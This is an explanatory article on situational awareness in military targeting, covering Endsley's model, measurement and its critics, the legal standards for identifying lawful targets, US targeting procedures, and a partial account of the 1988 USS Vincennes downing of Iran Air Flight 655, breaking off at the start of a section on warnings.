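# Situational awareness in military targeting: how people and machines decide who is a threat

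## What situational awareness means and how it is measured

Situational awareness is a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what will probably happen next. Researchers, who often write "situation awareness", studied it mainly with fighter pilots in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and the idea has since spread to air traffic control, anaesthesia and accident investigation. In military targeting, it is the knowledge behind a decision to attack. In several well-documented cases, that knowledge was wrong and US forces attacked what they thought was an enemy: a cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, missile batteries destroyed friendly jets in 2003, and a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

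A crew or machine deciding whether it may treat someone as a threat can hardly apply the law's tests for a lawful target until it has noticed what is there, identified it and formed some view of what it will do next. Psychologists divide awareness into much the same three parts.

### Endsley's three levels

The most widely used account comes from Mica Endsley, an engineer who later served as chief scientist of the US Air Force. Endsley defines situational awareness as perceiving the elements of an environment "within a volume of time and space" (level 1), comprehending their meaning (level 2) and projecting their status into the near future (level 3).

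For example, a white car approaches a soldier at a checkpoint at dusk. At level 1, the soldier sees the car, its speed, a figure at the wheel and a rear end that sits low. At level 2, the soldier combines these details with the knowledge that the car passed a warning sign without slowing and that the morning's briefing mentioned a car bomb. The low rear end could mean explosives or a family's luggage. At level 3, the soldier forecasts where the car will be in ten seconds and whether the driver will brake.

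The soldier can go wrong at any of these levels. A soldier who misses two children in the back seat has failed at perception. One who sees everything in the car but mistakes a driver with failed brakes for a bomber has failed at comprehension. One who correctly identifies the driver as a lost civilian can still fail at projection by misjudging whether the car will stop.

Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) point out in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* that the levels also run in a loop, because every action changes the situation that the person must then perceive again. This matters at a checkpoint, where a warning shot may make a frightened driver accelerate, which then looks like proof of an attack.

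US military doctrine uses terms that are easy to confuse with Endsley's. A common operational picture is a display of relevant information that several commands share, such as a map of friendly units and suspected enemy positions. A commander reaches situational understanding, which is close to Endsley's level 2, by applying analysis and judgement to such information. A shared display does not guarantee understanding, and if one symbol on it is wrong, every headquarters that relies on it may have the same error.

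In *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, a report for the US Air Force, Endsley and Jones (1997) applied the three levels to the battlefield. Their list of what a force needs to know includes both sides' positions, actions and intentions, as well as the terrain and conditions. They doubted that more data alone would provide this knowledge. The command centre in the 1991 Gulf War could handle more than 700,000 phone calls and 152,000 messages a day. The existing volume of information was already more than people could sort and absorb, and Endsley and Jones expected future sensor networks to produce far more.

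### How researchers measure it

Endsley's own method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers first interview experienced operators to list their goals, the decisions they make and the information they need for each decision. From that list, they write questions at all three levels. They then run a simulation, stop it at a moment the participant cannot predict, blank the screens and ask the questions. They score the answers against the simulator's record. For the checkpoint, the questions might be how many people are in the car, whether the driver has seen the sign, and whether the car will reach the barrier within ten seconds.

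The method also works with recordings, because researchers can check people's answers against them. In *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, Endsley and Rodgers (1997) showed 20 air traffic controllers replays of real operational errors and questioned them twice about what they had taken in.

SAGAT is mostly suited to simulators, because researchers must be able to pause the scenario and check operators' answers against what is actually happening in it. The questions interrupt the work and may steer attention towards whatever the researchers thought important. The method also penalises operators who choose not to memorise a detail because they know where to find it on the display. The Situation Present Assessment Method instead leaves the displays on and measures how long operators take to answer. Judgements of intent are harder to test with either method, since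 the driver's intention has a right answer in a simulator only because someone wrote it into the script.

Self-rating is much easier to use. On the best-known questionnaire, the Situational Awareness Rating Technique, operators rate their understanding of the situation, the demands on their attention and how much attention they had available. It suits almost any job and needs little preparation. But operators usually fill it in from memory after the mission, and they can't report what they failed to notice. According to Green and colleagues, its scores predict mission performance only weakly. Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis, which pooled earlier studies, found that subjective and objective measures of awareness diverge. This is a serious weakness in targeting, because a crew that has confidently mistaken an airliner for a fighter would rate its own awareness highly. Ratings by an observer avoid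 the memory problem, but the observer sees only behaviour and has to guess what the operators understand.

Green and colleagues advise against inferring awareness from performance scores alone, such as hits and errors, because good awareness only makes a good decision more likely. A soldier who misreads a car as a threat but doesn't fire because his rifle jams gets the same result as one who understands that the driver is lost.

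Green and colleagues also criticize operational testing more broadly, meaning the last trials before a military system enters service. Buyers commonly require new equipment to maintain or improve situational awareness, but no standard method exists for checking that it does, and testers' measurements are inconsistent and rarely objective. A manufacturer's claim that a display "improves situational awareness" may therefore be based on little more than a questionnaire. Green and colleagues want buyers to specify which of Endsley's levels a system should improve, and testers to compare operators using the new system with operators using the older one.

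In 1996 Debra Jones and Endsley sorted the awareness errors in incident reports that pilots and controllers had voluntarily submitted to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Failures of perception (level 1) made up 76% of the errors, failures of comprehension about 20%, and failures of projection the rest. Level 1 includes information that never reached the crew or was hard to make out, so the 76% partly reflects poor equipment and communication, not only people failing to look.

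Peacetime flying is also an imperfect guide to combat, since airline pilots seldom have to judge whether another aircraft means to attack them. The proportions of each type of error vary with the kind of work. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* applied the same scheme to hospital incidents and found that failures of comprehension were nearly as common as failures of perception.

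### Whether "loss of awareness" explains an error

Jones and Endsley worked from accounts that people wrote after something had gone wrong. Critics of situation awareness think the concept does the most harm in such after-the-fact accounts. *State-of-Science*, a review of the field, notes that situation awareness has no universally accepted definition and is unusually disputed.

In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel criticized their field for presenting everyday explanations as science. They argued that these explanations replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. They also argued that no evidence could refute the explanations and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. Their main example was "complacency", the supposed tendency of operators to relax when automation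 is running.

Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, criticizes the use of lost awareness to explain accidents. Investigators say a crew lost awareness because it was complacent, then cite the lost awareness as evidence of complacency. Dekker argues that "loss of situation awareness" is only the gap between what the crew knew then and what the investigator knows now. Anyone can find such a gap after an accident, because by then everyone knows which detail mattered.

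Courts and inquests have nevertheless adopted the term. Dekker cites a coroner's verdict on three British soldiers whom an American jet killed by mistake in Afghanistan in 2007. The coroner found that the crew had lost "situational awareness" and were watching the wrong village when they released their bomb. That description may well be right, but it leaves out why the crew were looking at that village, who had told them what, and whether anybody could have corrected them. In another case Dekker describes, prosecutors treated an operator's lost awareness as criminal negligence. The term also remains common in safety research. Flight Safety Foundation's *Situationally Unaware* describes a November 2024 US Federal Aviation Administration study of 155 reports on helicopter ambulance flights. Situational awareness was the human factor cited most often in those reports.

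Other critics want to keep the concept but argue that awareness belongs to a whole system of people and equipment rather than to individuals. Stanton, Stewart and colleagues (2006) developed this view in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*. In *Broken components versus broken systems*, Salmon, Walker and Stanton used it to answer Dekker. They agree with Dekker that blaming an individual's lost awareness explains nothing, and propose that investigators study how information passes, or fails to pass, between people, instruments and documents.

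Salmon and colleagues use the example of a 2007 collision at a railway crossing near Kerang, Australia, where a truck hit a passenger train and 11 passengers died. The official investigation found no causal role for the train, the truck or the warning devices, and said that the driver had not responded adequately to the warnings. Prosecutors charged the driver, but a jury acquitted. Salmon and colleagues identified several factors that the investigation's conclusion had left out. The responsible organisations had not passed on reports of earlier near misses. A risk-assessment tool had rated the crossing too low for an early upgrade to full barriers, and physical features hid the approaching train. The driver had also used the crossing once a week for seven years without encountering a train.

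This account is far more useful than "the driver lost awareness" because it lists particular failures. Saying only that "the system lost awareness" would just rename the accident, which is what Dekker complains about.

Endsley replied in 2015 with a paper listing seven fallacies in the critics' account of the model. Endsley argued that the levels are not a rigid sequence and that the model does not treat the mind as isolated from its surroundings. Endsley and Jones had already listed interface design, workload, complexity and automation as factors that shape awareness, and had written at length about teams. Endsley defines team awareness by whether each member has the awareness their own job requires. On this view, a display that contains a vital fact is not aware of it, and the crew does not know the fact if nobody has read the display.

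The objection that no evidence could refute the concept of situational awareness is even weaker, because experimenters can measure awareness before any outcome is known. Green and colleagues describe an experiment by Endsley in which operators monitoring a fully automated system understood the situation less well than those working with partial or no automation, though the experiment could have found the opposite.

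Endsley's reply works for laboratory studies, where researchers can freeze the displays and question the crew. It is much less useful in an inquiry into a mistaken strike, because nobody questioned the crew this way just before they fired. Investigators have recordings, logs and the memories of people who may face punishment. They can often establish what information existed, who had it and where it stopped being passed on, so the distributed view is a better guide for them.

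### What the levels mean for a machine

Software has no awareness in Endsley's sense, which concerns a human mind, but the three levels still help describe how much of the work a machine has done. Level 1 is detecting an object, as when a program marks a patch of video as a car. Level 2 is knowing the object's role, which is seldom clear from the video because a taxi and a car bomb can look alike from outside. Level 3 is judging intent.

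Projection covers two very different tasks, predicting movement and judging intent. A computer can estimate where the car will be in ten seconds from its speed and direction, and can do so better than a soldier. But even a precise forecast of the car's path doesn't show what the driver wants. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) observe in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that a machine functions properly only when its inputs fit categories defined in advance. A program that sorts drivers into "hostile" and "not hostile" has no category for one who is merely lost and behaving strangely.

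Militaries use two main kinds of system in targeting. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person authorises the attack. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. People also describe these systems by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it attacks without human approval or supervision.

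These phrases describe who holds the controls, not how much that person understands. As Hollnagel and Dekker recount, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noticed in 1983 that designers automate a job because a machine does it more reliably than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. The checker needs to understand the work well enough to take over, yet has less and less of it to do.

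A false positive is a person or object wrongly labelled as a target. Precision is the share of labelled targets that are real targets, and it depends heavily on how rare real targets are. Suppose 1,000 cars pass the checkpoint and 10 carry attackers. A program flags 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, which is about 50 cars. Only 9 of the roughly 59 flagged cars are dangerous, so the program's precision is about 15%. Someone who hears only that the program catches 90% of attackers might well assume that a flagged car is almost certainly hostile, when about 85% of flagged cars are harmless.

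Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Confirmation bias, which can occur with or without a machine, is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. Experience does not reliably prevent these biases. Green and colleagues note that expert air traffic controllers can miss that an aircraft's type differs from the one on its flight strip, because they see what they expect to see. The two biases can combine at the checkpoint. A soldier who has accepted a program's incorrect labeling of a car as a threat may think the driver is hesitating before an attack if the car slows down, or starting one if it speeds up.

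## How a lawful target or an imminent threat is supposed to be identified

The soldier at the checkpoint can have legal grounds for firing at the car based on either the driver's status or the driver's conduct. If the driver belongs to the enemy's forces, that status allows the soldier to attack even if the driver is unarmed and on the way home. Based on conduct, the soldier may use force in self-defence against anyone who is attacking or about to attack.

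In Endsley's terms, judging status mostly requires comprehension (level 2), while judging that an attack is coming requires projection (level 3). Status can also replace threat as the ground for an attack. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in a handbook for US military lawyers, explains that certain senior US authorities can declare a force hostile. Troops may then attack its members without first seeing them do anything threatening, unless those members are surrendering or too wounded or sick to fight. The soldier then needs to know which force the driver belongs to, and the driver's behaviour matters mainly as evidence of that.

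### Who and what is a lawful target

The duty of distinction requires armed forces to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. The duty appears in article 48 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and articles 49 to 52 give the details. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts many of its targeting rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

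Article 52 sets a two-part test for objects. The object's nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets the first part by its nature, but a house usually meets it only through use. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) gives the example of a house where fighters have stored weapons. The house is a lawful target only if the fighters still use it or are going to use it again, so an attacker who is right about its past use can still be wrong about whether it is a lawful target now.

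Civilians are people who belong to neither the armed forces nor an organised armed group. They lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of war, proposed three tests for this in 2009:

- **Threshold of harm:** the act is likely to damage one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects.
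- **Direct causation:** the act causes that harm directly, either by itself or as an integral part of a coordinated operation.
- **Belligerent nexus:** the purpose of the act is to support one side in the conflict against another.

Schmitt and Schauss mention a person digging a hole beside a road. The act meets all three tests if the digger is burying a bomb to hit a military convoy, and none if the digger is clearing a drain. A neighbour who cooks the bomber's dinner fails the causation test because the help is only indirect. A robber who shoots a soldier for money fails the nexus test, though the soldier may still shoot back in self-defence.

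Lawyers disagree about whether people who belong to an armed group but don't fight can be attacked. The ICRC would allow attacks at any time only on members with a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role in the fighting. The United States, like Schmitt and Schauss, holds that any member is a lawful target, with exceptions such as medical staff. Aftergood's *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (2016), a summary of US targeting standards, includes the chief accountant of a terrorist group as an example of an individual target. The US view would allow US forces to kill the accountant, while the ICRC's generally would not. The example doesn't prove that they would do so, because the US definition of a target also covers actions other than an attack.

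### Doubt and the duty to check

Article 50 obliges attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Article 52 has a similar presumption for homes, schools, places of worship and other objects that normally serve civilians. Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough, and Schmitt and Schauss write that the treaty's negotiators left the question open. Applied literally, the articles would forbid most attacks, because some doubt nearly always remains. Britain's military manual applies the presumption to people only in cases of "substantial doubt", and adds that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect troops.

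The United States went further and denied that customary law contained any such presumption. The 2016 edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual warned that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and encourage fighters to hide among civilians. The Pentagon reversed its position in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The revised manual adds that being a man of military age is not enough on its own to make someone a target.

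Michael Meier, a senior law-of-war adviser to the US Army, welcomed the revision in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) and argued that US forces already presumed civilian status. That is hard to reconcile with an Army legal deskbook, quoted on the national security law site Lawfare, which stated that the United States did not apply the presumption to objects as a matter of law. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) called the change a mistake that could endanger both groups. Another Lieber Institute post noted that lawyers must now advise commanders to presume civilian status but cannot tell them how much certainty overcomes the presumption.

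The revision therefore matters most when a commander knows almost nothing about a person. It matters much less when the evidence conflicts, but it may still have some effect, because confirmation bias will probably lead an analyst who starts from "civilian" to read an ambiguous gesture differently from one who starts from "suspect".

A commander who lacks information must also try to get it. Article 57, on precautions in attack, obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be military, or if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, which is the rule of proportionality. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so a headquarters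 with a drone overhead and hours to spare must do more checking than a patrol under fire.

In 2023, the Pentagon added a section on verifying targets to its Law of War Manual. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, explained in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* that the section gives examples of common precautions. She also stressed that the law does not prevent commanders from acting quickly on a good-faith assessment of what they know.

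### What counts as an imminent threat

US forces take their rules on self-defence from the Standing Rules of Engagement, whose current version dates from 2005. Commanders adapt these rules to each theatre and mission. The rules may pass through as many as nine further levels of command before reaching a soldier, often as a pocket card, according to Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's War with the Rules of Engagement*.

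The US standing rules of engagement permit self-defence against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people or property it has designated for protection. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of them. Both definitions also cover force that would impede a US mission, so a threat can qualify even if it endangers no one's life.

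Under the rules, "imminent" has a much looser meaning than in everyday use and "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". Troops are to judge imminence from all the facts and circumstances known to them at the time, and people at any level of command may do so. A unit should try to calm the situation if time and circumstances permit, but is not obliged to.

Allowing force before the first shot makes sense because a ship's crew that waits to see an incoming missile may have only seconds to react, and a soldier who waits for a car bomb to explode cannot respond at all. But if a threat can be imminent without being immediate, a prediction can replace an observation. The soldier at the checkpoint can at least see the car coming. A drone crew may see three men put something long into a truck and infer that they will attack a patrol an hour later. That inference depends on several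 guesses about what the object is, who the men are, where they will drive and what they want, and the men have not yet done anything that would distinguish them from farmers with tools.

A stricter definition would reduce the number of guesses and often leave time to wait for better evidence, but some guesswork would remain because intent always has to be inferred from behaviour. The US handbook warns military lawyers that coalition partners often understand self-defence differently, and that US troops keep their own right of self-defence even when they serve under a coalition's rules.

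The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wants looser rules. In a 2025 speech to the country's generals and admirals, he condemned "stupid rules of engagement" and promised "maximum lethality". The Just Security article argues in response that the rules convey legal limits and national strategy to soldiers, and that a defence secretary can relax the parts based on policy but not those required by law.

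### Mistakes of fact and disputes about category

Some wrongful attacks begin with a factual error, as when a crew mistakes a drain for a bomb pit. Better cameras would not prevent those that begin with a disputed view of whom the law allows a state to kill.

The dispute over the US strikes on alleged drug boats, which began in the Caribbean in September 2025, is mainly about whether the people on board belong to a category that may lawfully be attacked. The Trump administration calls them "narco-terrorists" and says the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels. The Just Security article on Hegseth argues that the early strikes had no clear justification in self-defence and that the Coast Guard could have stopped the boats safely, as it routinely does. Even if surveillance proved that every boat carried cocaine, critics would still object, because smuggling is a crime and does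 not by itself make someone a combatant or a direct participant in hostilities. A strike on a fishing boat mistaken for a smuggling boat would also involve a mistake of fact.

The cases in the following sections are mostly mistakes of fact, but the two kinds of error can compound each other. A broader category of lawful target makes weaker evidence seem enough to place someone in it. For example, if any member of an armed group is a lawful target, the attacker needs only evidence of membership and doesn't have to find out what the person does.

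### How certain an attacker must be

The US military's usual standard is positive identification (PID), which it defines as reasonable certainty that a proposed target is a legitimate military target. Israel has also described its standard for the 2014 Gaza war as reasonable certainty. Neither country defines the phrase as a percentage. Schmitt and Schauss, who have taught these rules to troops, think the word "positive" is misleading because it suggests a fixed threshold, whereas the legal threshold depends on the circumstances.

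In 2013, the Obama administration adopted a stricter policy for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. It required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no non-combatants would be hurt. The first Trump administration reportedly required only reasonable certainty that the target was present, but still required near certainty that no civilians would be hurt.

Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* distinguishes certainty that a particular man is in a house from certainty that he is a terrorist. The presidential guidance required near certainty that he was present, but left the standard for deciding whether he was a terrorist to other military rules. A crew could therefore be almost sure it had found the man on the list even if analysts had been wrong to put him there.

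The legal standard is what a reasonable commander would decide in good faith on the information available at the time. It excludes judgement in hindsight, which Dekker criticises in accident inquiries. The certainty required depends on the circumstances. According to the Just Security article on certainty, an official who authorises a strike weeks ahead, far from any battlefield and with plenty of intelligence, may legally need something close to near certainty. A soldier under fire needs much less. The ICRC likewise ties the required certainty to the intelligence available, the urgency, and the harm that a mistake would cause to either side.

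Several scholars have tried to make this sliding scale more exact. Schmitt and Schauss describe a proposal by Geoffrey Corn, a former US Army lawyer, to borrow standards of proof from US law. Corn would require only reasonable suspicion for obvious military targets such as enemy troops, probable cause for objects that civilians normally use, and a preponderance of the evidence for civilians who seem to be taking part in hostilities. For unconventional targets far from active fighting, he would require something like clear and convincing proof.

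The philosopher and lawyer Adil Haque argues that before any attack on a person, the evidence that the person is a lawful target must at least clearly outweigh the evidence against it and be reliable enough to justify belief. The less dangerous it would be to spare the target, the more certainty Haque would require above that minimum. Haque reasons that killing an innocent person by mistake is morally worse than failing to stop someone who may then kill.

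Schmitt and Schauss reject Corn's fixed tiers and Haque's moral premise. They argue that the more valuable the target, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. They express this as an inequality, in which an attack is lawful if

*value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > weight of the unintended harm × probability of causing it*

The probability of achieving the effect is the product of the chance that the identification is correct, the chance that the weapon kills or destroys the target, and the degree to which doing so would bring about the desired effect. This last factor is low if, for example, the target is a leader whom the group can replace in a day. The probability of unintended harm is the chance that the identification is wrong multiplied by the chance that the weapon works.

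For a strike on one person, the weapon is about equally likely to kill whether that person is a fighter or a civilian, so that factor cancels out. Let *p* be the probability that the identification is correct, *V* the military value of the strike (including how far the death would bring about the desired effect) and *H* the weight given to killing a civilian by mistake. The condition becomes *pV* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or

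*p* > *H* / (*H* + *V*)

If the target seems to be a low-level fighter whose death is worth a quarter of *H*, the attacker must be more than 80% sure. If the target seems to be a senior commander whose death is worth four times *H*, the attacker need only be more than 20% sure.

Schmitt and Schauss warn that nobody can measure these values and that commanders should not use the formula as a calculator. Still, if the chance that the person is a commander is just over 20%, he or she is almost four times as likely to be a civilian, and it is hard to see how an attacker could say that the presumption of civilian status no longer applied. Schmitt and Schauss do recognise a minimum, but it rules out only attacks based on speculation. Haque's minimum would prohibit this strike and fits article 50 better.

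The formula also lowers the standard for identification when attackers are most likely to be wrong. Senior commanders are rare, so most people who resemble one are someone else, just as most of the cars flagged at the checkpoint were harmless. Attackers have the strongest motive to believe an identification when the target is valuable.

### How a planned target is checked

US forces use the term "deliberate targeting" for attacks on targets they have studied in advance. Suppose analysts think an armed group has its headquarters in a three-storey building in a town. In target development, they establish what the building does for the enemy and collect the evidence in an electronic folder. US standards distinguish the adversary from the target. In Aftergood's summary, a terrorist network is an adversary, and a front company that ships weapons for it would be a target.

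Intelligence specialists then vet the folder, checking whether its information is accurate and current. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* quotes a rule against starting this review if the folder lacks basic information about possible collateral damage. The folder must also estimate what intelligence the United States would gain or lose by the strike, since a headquarters under surveillance may be more useful intact.

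The command next validates the target by checking that a US attack on the building would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Vetting, not validation, tests whether the building really is a headquarters, so a lawyer can correctly validate a target on the facts in the folder even when those facts are wrong.

The command must also compare the target with the latest no-strike list, a database of hospitals, schools, religious sites and other protected places. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the procedure. If the enemy has turned a listed school into a weapons store, the regional commander or a delegate must normally take it off the list before an attack, and record when and why. A school inside a military base counts as a school unless someone confirms otherwise. These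 safeguards work only if the school is in the database.

Before the attack, staff must answer five questions, which in plain terms are:

1. Has somebody positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would another weapon or method reduce the harm and still achieve the mission?
4. If not, how many civilians will the attack probably kill or injure?
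5. Is that harm excessive compared with the military advantage, and does a more senior commander need to decide?

Certified analysts estimate the collateral damage in up to five stages, stopping once the risk falls below a set threshold. If the expected casualties exceed the limit for the operation, the decision goes to a more senior level, and for some sensitive targets to the defence secretary or the president. Commanders should normally use imagery no more than 90 days old, though they can extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change nearby. Even recent imagery can miss civilians who have since moved into a building. The method also leaves out passing cars and pedestrians whose presence analysts cannot reasonably predict.

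The first question matters most because, according to a footnote in the 2015 instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. The casualty estimate does not guard against this error, because it counts the people around the target and assumes that the target itself has been correctly identified. If the supposed headquarters is really a block of flats, the strike will kill the residents even if the estimate for the neighbouring houses is accurate. The same edition reworded the question to make clear that identification is not mainly the job of the analysts who estimate the damage. These analysts, the lawyer and the commander all rely on somebody else's identification, so several signatures may depend on one piece of intelligence.

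These checks also need staff. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that Hegseth removed senior military lawyers and abolished "civilian environment teams", which were meant to limit harm to civilians. Turse's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (July 2026) reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. A month later, Rose and Allam's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* reported that US forces had killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts, and that the Pentagon might partly restore the programme. The timing alone does not prove that the cuts caused those deaths, since the United States also went to war with Iran in that period.

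### What changes when time is short

Dynamic targeting is for targets that appear too late for the planned process, such as a rocket launcher that drives out of a garage. The crew or headquarters has to find the target, fix its location, track it, decide what to do, attack and assess the result, perhaps within minutes. The legal duties stay the same, but less checking is feasible.

| Check | Planned target | Target that appears suddenly | Self-defence |
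|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Analysts build a folder and specialists vet it | The people watching the target judge it, with whatever intelligence they can get in time | The unit judges whether there is a hostile act or hostile intent |
| No-strike list | Staff check it and must remove a listed site before an attack | Staff still check it, but can skip the removal if intelligence confirms military use | Troops can return fire from a listed site without removing it first |
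| Collateral damage | Certified analysts make a formal estimate | A controller, observer or aircrew may make a quick estimate in the field | The estimate does not limit the right of self-defence |
| Approval | A commander decides after a staff review | A commander with delegated authority decides quickly | The unit's commander, or sometimes an individual, decides |

The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the quick field estimate a "degraded mode" that creates more risk. People usually give it aloud, though they should document it for later review. A certified analyst should still be in the chain of approval.

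When a target appears suddenly, review by someone who has not been watching it tends to disappear first. In the planned process, an analyst in another building can open the folder and object that the photograph is old or the source unreliable. With a sudden target, the people who first identified an object as a launcher may also be the ones who confirm it, and everyone else hears their description over the radio. If they are wrong, a quick legal review will probably not reveal it, because the lawyer hears the same description.

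Self-defence removes even more of the process, so the loose definition of "imminent" matters more. A rule meant for a soldier with two seconds to decide can also cover a commander who has half an hour, which is enough time to send another aircraft, check the no-strike list or keep watching. But once someone has described the people under observation as an imminent threat, the rules no longer require most of those checks.

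## The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The Airbus had left Bandar Abbas, in southern Iran, seven minutes earlier on a scheduled flight to Dubai. The cruiser's crew thought the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack them.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system whose radar and computers can track several hundred ships and aircraft at once. Aegis also recorded its radar data and many of the buttons its operators pressed, so investigators could compare the crew's memories with the data. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, whose findings appear in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The recordings leave no real doubt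 that the airliner was climbing steadily inside its assigned airway, but people still disagree about why the crew believed otherwise.

### The gunfight under the airway

Iran and Iraq were at war and attacking merchant ships in the Persian Gulf, and the US Navy was escorting tankers there. In May 1987, Iraq mistakenly attacked an American frigate, USS Stark. Washington then told its commanders that they did not have to wait to be shot at before responding. In the days before 3 July 1988, crews in the Gulf received warnings of Iranian attacks around the 4 July holiday. They also learned that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared.

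At about 06:15 GMT on 3 July, a helicopter from the Vincennes reported that Iranian gunboats had fired at it. Cox (2018) writes in *The Fog of War*, a history published by the US Navy, that one boat had fired ten machine-gun rounds ahead of the helicopter. The cruiser's captain, William Rogers, headed for the boats at maximum speed and crossed into Iranian waters. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded US forces in the Gulf, gave permission to fire without knowing the ship was there. The Vincennes opened fire at 06:43, four minutes before Flight 655 took off.

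### Seven minutes

The tapes and the crew's testimony give this sequence, with distances in nautical miles:

| Time (GMT) | Airliner's distance and altitude on the tapes | Aboard the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles, 900 ft | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 ft | The computer changes its track number from 4474 to 4131 |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 ft | The ship sends its first radio warning |
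| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 ft | An operator reports a military transponder code and a possible F-14; one of the ship's two main guns jams |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 ft | Less agrees that the ship may fire at 20 miles but tells it to warn the aircraft first; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 ft | Rogers decides to wait |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 ft | Rogers hears that the aircraft is descending |
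| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 ft | Rogers turns the firing key at 06:54:05, and the missiles hit 38 seconds later at 13,500 ft |

The "assumed enemy" label came from a standing instruction that covered every aircraft leaving Iran. When the aircraft appeared, the operator responsible for identification checked the airline timetable for a matching flight, but Flight 655 was 27 minutes late. Cox adds that the dark control room and a difference in time zones made the timetable harder to use.

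Rogers focused on the gunboats for most of these minutes. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim its working gun at them, which threw books and loose equipment around the control room. Rogers relied on one trusted officer for information about aircraft, and that officer also had to send updates to Less by radio.

When one officer called out that the plane was a "possible" commercial aircraft, Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. Nobody else in the room challenged the F-14 label.

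### The transponder code and the altitude

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio system that queries an aircraft and reads its coded reply. Mode II replies come from military aircraft, while both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III. Flight 655 sent Mode III code 6760 from take-off until the missiles hit. The operator who announced an F-14 had seen Mode II code 1100, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

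The Fogarty inquiry concluded that the IFF signal was probably real but came from another aircraft. The operator had selected the airliner on the screen as it took off, and its symbol followed it out to sea. But the IFF set kept checking for replies near the airfield for almost 90 seconds, because the operator had to move its search area by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

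The main Aegis computer never linked a Mode II code to Flight 655. A petty officer who coordinated tactical information queried the aircraft again and received only Mode III, but remained convinced that it was an F-14. His belief had some basis, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used all the modes. But for the same reason, the second query could hardly have weakened the F-14 theory, although it could have strengthened it.

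The altitude error is harder to explain. Several operators testified that the aircraft was descending before Rogers fired, and the ship's report afterwards put it at 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots. The tapes show it climbing through more than 12,000 feet at about 385 knots. Thirty-three seconds after the first missile hit, the airliner fell through roughly 7,800 feet. At least some of the crew probably saw that altitude after the strike and misremembered seeing it before.

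The ship recorded its radio warnings but not its internal voice circuits, so the evidence for what people in the control room said about altitude is their testimony. The warnings gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. The operator who sent the warnings on the military frequency read out the first three figures. He later testified that the aircraft had started descending between 25 and 20 miles away, but the tapes show it climbing from 8,400 feet to about 10,000 over that distance.

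### Warnings that nobody answered

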